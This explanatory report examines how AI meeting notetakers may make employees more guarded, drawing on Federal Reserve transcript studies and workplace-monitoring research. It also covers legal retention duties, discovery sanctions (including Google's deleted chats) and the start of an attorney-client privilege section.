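Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings explain their findings. The committee follows rules close to those of a federal openness law, and these rules would prevent all the members from gathering informally to decide policy. When the researchers excluded every governor except the chairman from the analysis, their main results became stronger, so governors settling matters in advance cannot fully explain the change in the official discussion.

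### How far this carries over to an office

Recording itself seems to have mattered little. Staff had been taping members for years before 1993, when members' expectations about who would read their words changed. A company that uses a transcript to draft minutes and then deletes it would be closer to the Fed before 1993 than one that keeps every transcript in a searchable memory. Deletion works only while employees believe it happens. The Fed's members also believed their records were being deleted, but the records had been kept.

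The Fed's transcripts also had different readers. They went to outsiders five years later, whereas a manager can read an AI summary the same afternoon and use it in a pay review, which seems likely to make people more cautious. But Greenspan sat through every meeting before and after 1993, so he learned nothing new from publication about who disagreed with him. We therefore can't learn from the Fed studies what happens when a boss gains access to conversations she used to miss. Experiments with ordinary monitored employees are better evidence on that.

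FOMC members were senior experts with staff to prepare their figures, and governors' full terms last 14 years. A product manager with ten meetings a week has no time to write a statement for each, so the discipline effect may well be weaker for her. She also has less protection if she annoys somebody. These differences suggest that an ordinary company could get more conformity and less preparation than the Fed did, though nobody has shown this with the Fed's data.

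The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. All the studies except the laboratory experiment concern the same committee and the same change in its rules. If something else altered the committee's behavior in late 1993, it could bias their results in the same way.

The distinction between prepared and spontaneous speech is probably the most useful part for an employer. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setting committee tended to debate freely on the first day of its meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. A company could similarly run the notetaker while people give their updates and switch it off for the open discussion.

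If a company leaves half an hour of the official agenda unrecorded, it will have no transcript of the part where people are most likely to change their minds. But if it records everything, some of that discussion may move to an earlier call among people who know one another well. The unrecorded half hour at least includes the colleague in another city, who would be left out of that call and would hear two people agree without learning that they had disagreed an hour earlier.

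## How people behave when software records or monitors them

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether an AI notetaker makes people at work disagree less. The closest controlled studies put AI into meetings for other purposes, as Houtti and colleagues did with their feedback agent. The available evidence comes from recorded meetings, without unrecorded ones for comparison, and from research on people who knew their work was being tracked.

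### What the Read AI study measured

*Power Dynamics in Meetings*, by the organizational researcher Rebecca Hinds, is the largest study of meetings with a notetaker present. Hinds analyzed 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings that Read AI's software captured over 60 days in more than 30 industries. After adjusting for how many of each group attended, she found that managers spoke only about 3% more than individual contributors (employees who manage nobody). In an hour-long meeting of two managers and six individual contributors, each manager would speak about 13 seconds longer than each contributor. Women spoke about 9% more than their share of the attendees would predict.

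Computerworld's *How AI could transform corporate meetings* (2026) reports that Read AI commissioned the study. Read AI also supplied the data, and its software was running in every meeting, so Hinds had no unrecorded meetings for comparison. She compared her figures with older research in which senior people dominate meetings, but that research involved other organizations. Hinds acknowledges that companies that adopt such tools may already run their meetings more carefully. In Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*, she writes that she can't say AI caused the shift, because nobody knows how the same meetings would have gone without it.

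Publicity about the study was less careful than the study itself. Read AI's *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) claims that the presence of AI eliminates "self-censoring", which the study did not measure. Fortune used causal terms, reporting that recorded meetings "lead" individual contributors to speak nearly as much as managers.

Even if the software made people speak longer, they might not speak more candidly. An engineer can fill eight minutes with a progress report and never mention that she expects the product to fail. After members at the Federal Reserve learned of the transcripts, they spoke more words in policy discussions but dissented less. Speaking time is a better measure of influence than of candor. In a master's thesis, Drisdelle (2026) found that women spoke less than men in groups and that this helped explain why they were less likely to emerge as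 leaders.

Hinds suggests that women's larger share of the talking may come from people being more careful about how much they say when they know software is recording them. If she is right, the software works partly by making people hold back. That helps when a director cuts short a speech, but he might also drop an objection, and data on speaking time would not show the difference.

The results from hybrid meetings are harder to explain. People in a conference room spoke more than five times as much per head as remote participants, even though the software recorded both groups. Hinds thinks people sitting together forget about the software. Shared microphones might also be responsible. If the software counted three people sharing a microphone as one, the apparent speaking time per person would triple.

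Some practitioners report that recording makes people more guarded. In Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, one of the consultancy's practice heads says people are in "presentation mode" because they are thinking about who will read the transcript. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) warns that people working in a second language may fear a permanent record of their mistakes. Both claims are plausible, and many of the professionals Cardon interviewed expected something similar, but neither article offers measurements.

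### Brainstorming under an AI monitor

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on what happens when people believe that an AI system is watching them. Each compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by a person.

In the first study, 107 people recalled an occasion when each kind of monitor had evaluated them. The second took place on Zoom, where 157 students worked in groups on ideas for a theme park. Some groups met a research assistant who would check on them. The others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was just a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

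The second experiment was flawed because the two monitors behaved differently. The human assistant left the call, came back and delivered the message aloud, while the supposed AI stayed throughout and sent text. In the third experiment, with 117 participants, both monitors stayed on the call without video and sent the same written message.

In the fourth study, 814 people imagined working in a call center where either an algorithm or a person would analyze some of their calls. The researchers told half of them that the analysis was meant to evaluate their performance, and the other half that it was meant to help them develop.

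| Experiment | Measure | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalled monitoring | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| 2. Theme park | Ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| | Criticized the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| 3. Theme park, closer match | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| | Criticized the monitoring | 12% | 0% |
| 4. Imagined calls, for evaluation | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
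| 4. Imagined calls, for development | Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 3.18 | 3.03 (no significant difference) |

Students who thought AI was monitoring them produced 27% fewer ideas in the second experiment and 20% fewer in the third. They also complained more, although only seven of them (12%) complained in the third experiment. Their weaker sense of autonomy statistically accounted for the extra complaints but not for the drop in ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating.

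The setup resembles a meeting with a visible bot, since participants saw an unfamiliar name on the call and believed that software was following the discussion. But the AI monitor also told them off, which a notetaker doesn't do. One participant complained that people were still thinking when "the AI monitor went off". None of the experiments had a group without monitoring, so they don't show whether people would have produced more ideas unobserved, and no participant had to contradict a boss.

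### Why other people preferred the machine

Five earlier experiments, with 3,499 participants in total, seem to point the other way. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved a person.

In the first experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test. About 79% chose the version run by an algorithm over the one run by a human analyst. In the second, 215 MBA students considered two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a human analyst controlled a badge tracking their social interactions. They rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They expected to feel freer with the algorithm and to worry less about what others thought of them.

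People preferred being tracked by technology to being tracked by a person, but they mostly disliked both. Both job ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. In the fourth experiment, 82% of the people assigned to a company with no monitoring liked their situation, compared with 47% of those tracked by technology and about 41% of those tracked by a person.

The purpose of the monitoring may explain why the two papers differ. In Schlund and Zitek's call-center experiment, the AI monitor reduced people's sense of autonomy only when it was used to evaluate them. In many of Raveendhran and Fast's scenarios, the person tracked received feedback, which feels more like help than evaluation.

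The purpose of the tracking can't be the whole explanation, however. In their third experiment, Raveendhran and Fast told some of the 1,101 participants that the company would use the data for personnel decisions. Those participants accepted tracking less, but still preferred tracking by an algorithm to tracking by a person (2.91 versus 2.59).

The difference may depend on whether the software also does the evaluating. In that third experiment, the algorithm analyzed the data and the company made the decisions. In Schlund and Zitek's evaluation scenario, the algorithm's analysis was itself the evaluation. People may be happy for software to monitor them, because it doesn't think less of them, but object when it also evaluates them, because they can't explain themselves to it. In *More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees* (Dean, 2024), Zitek says people feel that an evaluation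 comes "straight from the data" and that they cannot put it in context. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), which draws on surveys of 435 European crowdworkers, also treats this loss of context as central to how workers respond.

That explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it by varying who watches independently of who judges. The studies also measured different things. Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people what they would accept, while Schlund and Zitek's students had just received criticism from the monitor.

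A meeting notetaker could combine the disadvantages of monitoring by software and monitoring by people. Software does the recording, but a manager may read the transcript later, so employees would be wrong to feel reassured that no person is watching. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people might resist automated tracking more if they knew their supervisor would eventually see the data. Those who forget that a manager may read the transcript may speak freely and regret it. Guarded speech is therefore only one of the risks, and its absence doesn't show that staff are comfortable with who can read the record.

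### Monitoring across many workplaces

A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples, which gives a better idea of the size of monitoring's effects than a single study can. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, electronic monitoring correlated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as deliberately working slowly (0.09). Its correlation with performance was practically zero (−0.01).

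These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with about 46% of the others. The effects in individual workplaces could also differ widely from the average.

The purpose of the monitoring may explain some of those differences. Carroll's (2006) meta-analysis of monitoring that employers used to give feedback found that more monitoring was associated with better performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose. It also found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. The team's later journal version, which covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves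 performance.

More recent studies have found more favorable reactions to monitoring that aims to help staff improve. In an experiment by Schlund and Zitek, participants imagined working in a call center. Those monitored by an algorithm in the scenario rated their intention to quit at 5.20 out of 7 when its purpose was evaluation and 4.34 when it was development. This is good evidence that the stated purpose affects how people expect to feel, but because the job was imaginary, the experiment couldn't measure whether people would actually quit.

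Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees of Chinese internet finance companies. Those who thought their employer monitored them to help them work better reported better performance. So did those who thought the purpose was to prevent misconduct, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Employees rated both the monitoring and their own performance on statements such as "My work efficiency is very high". Confident employees who like their employer might well give high ratings to everything, so the survey is weak evidence that either kind of monitoring improves performance.

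Lu's *The algorithmic management paradox* (2026) reviewed 41 sources and concluded that software-based management is most likely to support performance when monitoring is meant to help workers improve and they can challenge the results. Lu also warns that findings from routine work, such as warehousing, may not apply to professional work. This seriously limits how far the review applies to meeting assistants, because disagreeing in meetings is professional work that productivity figures rarely capture. For example, an employee could answer as many calls as before but stop telling her manager that the script annoys customers.

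Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer says monitoring is meant to help employees develop and then uses it to evaluate them.

### Seven months of logged speech

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026), a study of one person, its lead author, gives the most direct account of someone censoring his own conversation for a machine. He has a speech impairment and usually talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. For seven months he saved everything he said this way to train a language model that would suggest phrases in his own style.

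He found himself avoiding swear words and certain jokes, so the log contained less of his slang and dark humor than his ordinary conversation. Before training the model, he also removed expressions he didn't want it to repeat unprompted. His caution seems reasonable, because the finished model still sometimes suggested intimate details of his life in unsuitable conversations.

He became more careful even though he had chosen to keep the log and no manager read it. An employee whose boss can search the transcript has more to worry about. But Weinberg and colleagues don't claim that his experience applies to other people, and he was probably more likely to notice his reactions because he was studying them. Avoiding a joke also harms an organization much less than withholding a warning.

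### Clinicians under observation

Being observed improves some behavior in hospitals. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI recording of pediatric emergencies, reviews research on this. In one study it cites, clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was observing them and 1.48 times when nobody was. Video can also help afterward. Teams that reviewed recordings of newborn resuscitations followed guidelines more closely.

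Everyone agrees that clinicians should clean their hands, so a clinician who is being observed knows how to look good. It's less obvious how a nurse can look good when she suspects a senior doctor has chosen the wrong drug. A recording might encourage her to speak up, because it would show that she did, or it might make her afraid of being recorded saying something wrong.

Some of the research that De Masi and colleagues cite suggests that recording makes people more guarded. Interviews about video review in trauma care found that team members expressed emotion less freely when recorded. In surveys, about half of physicians opposed recording consultations, often because they feared lawsuits. However, a meta-analysis found that people reported changing their behavior less for a camera than for a human observer. An unobtrusive AI notetaker might therefore affect people less than a manager sitting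 in the room.

### How directly each study tests guarded speech

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it addresses whether recording makes people hold back in meetings, not by study quality. One man's account of what he stopped saying therefore ranks above a meta-analysis of 70 samples.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve transcripts | The same committee before and after 1993 | Spoken dissent and questions |
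| Weinberg and colleagues | One person's usual way of talking | Expressions he avoided |
| Schlund and Zitek | AI monitor and human monitor | Ideas, complaints, sense of autonomy |
| Hinds | None | Speaking time in recorded meetings |
| De Masi and colleagues | Mostly observed and unobserved clinicians | Hand cleaning and reported changes in behavior |
| Siegel and colleagues | Different levels or types of monitoring | Stress, satisfaction, performance |
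| Raveendhran and Fast | Tracking by technology, by people, or none | Willingness to accept tracking |

AI notetakers probably make some people more guarded, especially when a superior can read the transcript. An employer can't tell from any of these studies whether people will withhold one objection a year or one in every meeting.

### An experiment that would settle it

A company with 50 teams that each make a decision at a weekly meeting could test how recording affects people's behavior in about six months. Each team would spend eight weeks under each of three arrangements, in random order. In the first, nobody records the meeting. In the second, an AI notetaker records it and only the participants can open the transcript. In the third, their department head can search the transcript too. Everyone would know which arrangement applied.

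The main difficulty is measuring what people say in the unrecorded meetings, because recording them would defeat the purpose of the study. The researchers could instead ask each participant, shortly before the meeting, to write down privately which decision they favor and what their most serious reservation is. Right after the meeting, before anyone sees the notes, each participant would list the objections they had heard. If Priya wrote beforehand that the supplier couldn't deliver on time, and none of her colleagues heard her say so, she probably held back. She might also have changed her mind or run out of time, but random ordering should make that about equally common under all three arrangements.

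If each meeting produced one private reservation, there would be 400 under each arrangement. If people voiced 60% of them in unrecorded meetings, a sample of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in recorded ones. The researchers would need more meetings than this, because people on the same team tend to behave alike. They should also ask who had read the papers beforehand, to test for a discipline effect, and check months later which decisions the teams had reversed.

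Employees would have to be free to refuse, and the most wary might do so, which would make any chilling effect look smaller than it is. Staff would also have to believe the company's promise that it would never see their private answers.

If people voiced fewer objections only when the department head could search the transcript, the company could keep its notetakers and restrict access to the transcripts. If they voiced fewer whenever a meeting was recorded, no matter who could search the transcript, restricting access wouldn't be enough, and teams would need some unrecorded time. Junior staff might also object more often with a notetaker running, because they could later prove that they had given a warning. If so, switching it off to protect candor would discourage objections from the people the company meant to help.

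## Retention duties and the use of transcripts as evidence

If somebody sues a company, their lawyers can usually demand any meeting transcripts that bear on the dispute, and a court can punish the company for having deleted them. A company can therefore get into trouble by keeping too much or by deleting too soon. Automatic deletion that is normally sensible can become unlawful once the company has reason to expect a lawsuit.

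### From a deletion schedule to a sanction

Suppose a manufacturer's software deletes meeting transcripts after 90 days. On March 3, the manufacturer's engineers discuss cracks in a valve. On May 20, a customer's lawyer writes that a valve has burst and that the customer intends to sue. The software is due to delete the March 3 transcript on June 1.

An American company can generally delete transcripts on any schedule until it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, unless a special law requires it to keep them. Koestel (2026), in *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks*, reports that many platforms delete them after 30 to 90 days and considers this fine for ordinary business. Once the company reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve evidence, and the letter of May 20 clearly gives it reason to anticipate one. It must issue a legal hold telling staff to keep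 anything relevant, and an administrator has 12 days to switch off automatic deletion for the engineers' meetings.

Koestel, a litigator, considers a hold notice incomplete if it doesn't mention meeting transcripts. Chat messages from the meeting need separate protection. Zoom saves them too, and the saved files can include private messages between participants.

A transcript can also change when the duty began. If an engineer said in a recorded meeting on March 3, "They're going to sue us over this," the customer could argue that the company anticipated the lawsuit 11 weeks before the letter arrived. If the judge agreed, the company should have kept a transcript from February 10, which its software deleted on May 11. One nervous remark might not persuade a judge, but the customer would probably never have heard of it without the March 3 transcript.

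A legal hold doesn't have to cover every meeting in the company. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) recommends keeping the AI summaries, transcripts and drafts that relate to the dispute, and recording the reasons for the choice.

Once the customer sues, discovery begins. Under the federal rules, the company normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents. It must hand over relevant, unprivileged material as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that employees' lawyers now routinely request meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

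If nobody stopped the June 1 deletion, the customer can ask for sanctions under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which covers lost electronic information. According to Grimm (2015), then a federal judge, a court must first find that the company should have kept the information because it anticipated litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace what it lost. A copy in another attendee's account could therefore save the company from sanctions.

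The company's intent then determines how severe the sanction can be. If the loss harmed the customer's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the customer tell the jury about the deletion. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the customer of the evidence before presuming that the transcript was unfavorable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, or deciding the case against the company.

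*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, explains that several federal appeals courts had allowed a presumption against a merely negligent party before the current rule took effect in December 2015. According to its notes, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the committee that wrote the rule was concerned that fear of severe sanctions was driving companies to spend too much on keeping data. A company that forgets to turn off automatic deletion is now in much less danger than one that leaves it on deliberately.

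Rule 37(e) doesn't cover words that nobody recorded. If the engineers had left the notetaker off on March 3, there would have been no transcript to lose. It's less clear what happens when software transcribes a meeting and immediately discards the audio, as Granola does. The customer could argue that the audio was evidence and that the company should have switched to a product that keeps it. The company could reply that the transcript contains nearly everything of value, but that reply would be less convincing if the dispute were about who said a particular sentence.

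### The size of the record

At 180 words a minute, a company that transcribes 500 hour-long meetings a week adds 5.4 million words to its records each week:

180 words × 60 minutes × 500 meetings = 5,400,000 words

An organization that holds 500 meetings a week and deletes each transcript after 13 weeks would have about 70 million words of transcripts at any time. If it kept them for five years, it would have 1.4 billion. Real meetings contain pauses, so the true figures would be lower. The transcripts are 54 times as long as minutes of 200 words per meeting, which would add only 100,000 words a week.

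A person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 4,900 hours to read the 13-week store and 97,500 hours, or nearly 49 working years, to read the five-year one. Lawyers would first narrow the text by searching for names, dates and topics, but if the search returned 1% of it, a reviewer would still have about 49 hours of reading with the shorter schedule and 975 hours with the longer one. Reviewers would also have to search for likely misspellings, since transcription software often garbles the names and technical terms that matter most.

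Many transcripts cover several subjects. A customer suing over a valve may request the transcript of an hour-long meeting in which engineers discussed the valve for five minutes and spent the rest on salaries, a rival's prices and a colleague's illness. Judges differ on whether a company may black out the irrelevant parts, and many dislike the practice because it lets the company decide what is irrelevant. A court order can restrict who sees the transcript, but the customer's lawyers may still read all of it.

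The volume of records used to give companies some protection because reading them was expensive. Language models can now read transcripts for both sides, so a company can find what it must hand over at lower cost, and its opponent can do the same for the most damaging sentence in that material.

### Copies that survive deletion

After the software deletes the March 3 transcript, copies of the summary may remain in inboxes and chat channels, as may a task in a project tracker such as "retest valve, supplier may be liable". The meeting memory's search index can contain passages from the transcript, and the vendor may have its own backups.

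A company in litigation may have to search its backups for deleted records. In its dispute with Google over deleted chats, the Justice Department pointed to an order that Google search backup files for chats it had already deleted. The federal rules let a company leave out sources that would be unduly burdensome to search, but a judge can still order a search for a good enough reason.

A company that deletes the transcript but keeps the summary may be worse off than one that keeps both. If, according to the summary, the engineers "accepted the risk" when one of them had only said that nobody had tested it yet, the transcript would be the best way to correct the error.

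A company must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". This includes transcripts on a vendor's servers if the company's administrators can download them. Notes in an employee's personal notetaker account are a harder case. Some federal courts ask whether the employer has a legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it could do so in practice. Haynes Boone's *Proler in Bloomberg Law on AI Notetaking* predicts that courts will have to decide who controls AI notes, particularly when a vendor can read or retain them.

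The company has no control over a notetaker that its customer brought to the call. If the company has lawfully deleted its own transcript on schedule and the customer still has one, the company has no copy of its own to check against the customer's.

A vendor's own lawsuits can also cause it to keep customers' data longer. The Arnold & Porter article on Mondaq describes a May 2025 order in a copyright case that required OpenAI to preserve all its output logs from then on. Later proceedings ended the requirement. While such an order is in force, a vendor may be unable to delete data as it usually promises, even for customers unconnected to the case.

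Questions that employees ask the assistant about past meetings can also become records. If a manager asks in June, "What did we know about the cracks in March?", the question suggests that she was worried, and the answer collects the relevant passages in one place. Arnold & Porter's lawyers list prompts, outputs and logs among the materials an opposing party may request.

### Google's deleted chats

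The best-known example of deleting records too soon is Google's handling of employee chat messages. From 2008, Google's internal chat system deleted messages between employees after 24 hours unless somebody turned the history setting on. The system kept deleting them after Google received a legal hold notice in a federal antitrust investigation, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Google left employees under a hold to decide which conversations to save. The Justice Department (2023) asked for sanctions in its case over Google's search business, arguing that the deletions had continued until February 8, 2023.

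Nobody can read the messages Google lost, so it is hard to know how many were relevant. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* collects court filings on the subject. In a lawsuit by Texas and other states, an expert estimated that Google had lost at least 18,566 of the 21,269 messages in one set of data, or 87%. The expert also found that none of the employees in the data had personally turned the history on. Edelman is a longstanding critic of Google, and the states had hired the expert, but the second finding is what one would expect from busy people who have to remember to change a setting in every conversation.

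Three federal judges considered these deletions in separate antitrust cases. Only James Donato, who was hearing Epic Games' suit over Google's app store, imposed a sanction. The Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order for Epic and Match Trial* (2023) records his conclusion that Google had intentionally failed to keep relevant chats and that this had harmed the plaintiffs' case. The sanction was an instruction that let jurors draw an inference against Google, which he called "a reasonable and proportionate remedy". Epic could question witnesses about their chat habits but couldn't mention the instruction in its opening statement.

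*Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), from the Northern District of California, states that jurors had seen evidence that chats "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation" and could infer that the messages would have been unfavorable to Google. The pretrial order had allowed the instruction to name specific subjects, such as Google's dealings with Samsung and Apple, but the final version named none.

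The jury unanimously found for Epic in December 2023, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict. The Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024) notes that the jury also heard 45 witnesses and saw more than 300 documents. The order also describes a widespread understanding within Google that people should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation.

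In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the search case but declined to impose sanctions, because they would not "move the needle" on his decision. He warned that a company that relies on its employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", according to New India Abroad's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*.

Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in April 2025 in a case about online advertising (IPWatchdog, *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain*, 2025). She wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but she had already found for the government on the available evidence (Bloomberg Government, *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

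Judges Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries, and neither needed to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable to Google to rule against it. An inference from lost evidence should matter more in a close case. Edelman complains that Google has suffered no real penalty for the deletions. Google disputes that it deserves one, and in June 2025 it told a New York court that advertisers asking for an adverse inference had waited too long and could not show that any relevant evidence was lost (MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025)).

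A company has more time to preserve records when its notetaker deletes them after 90 days than when its chat system deletes them after 24 hours. But it would repeat Google's mistake if it let each employee decide which transcripts to save once a legal hold was in place. Its position would be even worse if messages showed that managers chose a short retention period to keep evidence away from a particular opponent.

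### The rulings closest to meeting transcripts

Neither Koestel nor the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel cites a court decision that orders a company to produce AI meeting notes or penalizes it for losing them. Koestel wrote in March 2026, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* summarizes the firm's June 2026 memorandum. Such decisions may exist, because judges settle many disputes over documents in short orders that few people outside the case read. For now, lawyers rely on rulings about other kinds of records.

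In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in December 2025 to hand over millions of ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. According to the National Law Review, she held that privacy concerns did not rule out production. However, she refused to make the New York Times produce material from its own internal AI tools, partly because the request was irrelevant. A company can also object on grounds of relevance when an opponent asks for every meeting transcript instead of only those about the dispute.

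In March 2026, Judge Wang extended her order to two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. She also ordered production of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026)). A private journal is often more candid than a meeting, so an informal tone probably won't keep a meeting transcript out of court.

Prompts may be discoverable too. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert witness had used to analyze documents. The plaintiff objected, arguing among other things that the prompts did not exist, and the district court put the order on hold while it considered the objection (Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026)). Special disclosure rules apply to experts, so the order's reasoning may not apply to a manager's questions to a meeting memory.

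Even if a company must hand over a transcript, a court may refuse to rely on it. According to Haynes Boone's article, a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts in *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024) because they contained errors. Anyone using a transcript at trial must also offer evidence that it is authentic, such as testimony from a participant who remembers the conversation. Lawyers can still use a flawed transcript to decide whom to question and what to ask.

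### Brokers, public bodies and boards

Some organizations must keep certain records even if nobody is likely to sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications about their business, including internal memoranda, for at least three years. The rule doesn't generally require firms to record ordinary conversations, but an AI summary emailed to a client or circulated among traders looks much like any other written communication, and deleting it after 90 days could break the rule. Firms must also store such records in a form that nobody can alter, or keep a trail of every change, so a summary that users can overwrite without a record would be a problem.

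Between late 2021 and 2024, the SEC enforced these duties by charging more than 100 firms whose staff had discussed business through channels the firms did not preserve, such as personal text messages. The penalties totaled more than $2 billion.

Public bodies must also handle citizens' requests for their records. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to documents in an agency's control, whatever their format, though the agency can often withhold discussions that preceded a decision. The Federal Records Act allows officials to destroy records only according to an approved schedule, so an official who runs a notetaker in a planning meeting may create a record that she has no authority to delete.

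Open-meetings laws can require the kind of record that corporate lawyers try to avoid. When a federal agency led by several commissioners closes a meeting to the public, the Government in the Sunshine Act generally requires the agency to make a complete transcript or recording, although detailed minutes are enough in some cases. The agency must keep this record for at least two years.

A California city might be free to erase the recording of a meeting but not the AI transcript made from it. State law generally requires cities to keep their records for at least two years. Under the state's Brown Act, the public may inspect a local agency's recording of an open meeting, but the agency may erase it after 30 days. That exception covers audio and video and doesn't mention transcripts.

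Company boards have an incentive to keep good minutes, because minutes can help keep a transcript away from shareholders. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain books and records. Since March 2025, the law has listed these records, which include board minutes and materials given to the board but not transcripts. If a company has no minutes, however, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, and a transcript is an obvious candidate. Once the shareholder sues, the ordinary rules of discovery apply, and the company may have to produce the transcript even if it has good minutes.

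### Access requests in Europe

European law puts more pressure on companies to delete, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An employer with a real dispute may still keep data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Linklaters advises short retention periods, subject to any duty to preserve records.

People can also use their right to a copy of their personal data to gather evidence before a lawsuit. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment was entitled to a free first copy of his records without giving a reason. An employee who suspects discrimination could similarly ask for records of what colleagues said about her in meetings.

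When an employee asks for the meeting passages that name her, the employer may give her extracts instead of whole transcripts. But searchable transcripts make it much easier to find every such passage, so an employer will struggle to argue that looking would take too much work. In the UK, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, once she has asked for the passages, deleting them to prevent disclosure can be a crime.

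### Whether transcripts make the evidence fairer

Company lawyers mainly worry about jokes and offhand comments. Those quoted in the ABA Journal article *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* recommend human note-takers partly for this reason. One of them, Doug Raymond, wants minutes to have "the emphasis that the board would like".

Companies have some reason to worry, because the rules of evidence generally let an opponent use an employee's remark about her own work against her employer, even if she never testifies. If an engineer jokes, "Ship it, nobody reads the test report," a customer suing the company can quote her to the jury. The company can't use the same rule to introduce its own employees' reassuring remarks.

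But a transcript makes it easier to supply the missing context. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist on the rest if fairness requires it. The company could then show that the engineer's colleagues laughed and spent the next ten minutes on the test report. If the only evidence were a single email or one witness's memory of the joke, the company might have no context to add. However, the transcript may not capture the laughter, and a juror may remember the joke better than the explanation.

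Minutes reflect the board's preferred emphasis, so people outside the company have good reason to want another record. Without one, a customer injured by the valve would depend on documents the company wrote carefully and on witnesses it employs. In the advertising case, the Justice Department described chats as "an important window into the candid thought processes" of Google's employees. Transcripts could provide similar evidence of what employees thought during meetings. They could also help a company that behaved well, for instance by showing that its engineers took the cracks seriously and had sound reasons for thinking them harmless.

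Google's experience suggests that meeting transcripts may become less candid as employees learn how opponents use them in litigation. The company trained staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance" in writing, along with metaphors about war or sports. Judge Mehta noted that the case against Google lacked the blatantly anticompetitive messages found in earlier cases, and wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". If companies give similar training for recorded meetings, litigants will get much more text, but it may contain fewer candid statements, and colleagues will have to work out what speakers meant.

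## Attorney-client privilege when an AI tool is in the meeting

A company that has to hand over meeting transcripts in a lawsuit can withhold the privileged parts. But if a lawyer gave advice in the meeting, the other side may argue that the company gave up the privilege by letting a software vendor process the conversation. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether using an AI notetaker gives up the privilege, so lawyers are arguing from a handful of rulings about people who typed their legal problems into chatbots.

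### What the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication between a client and a lawyer if they meant to keep it confidential and did so, and if its purpose was to obtain or give legal advice. A company can be the client, and the privilege then covers what employees tell its lawyers so that the lawyers can advise it. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who told counsel about a crack must still answer if the other side asks whether she saw one.

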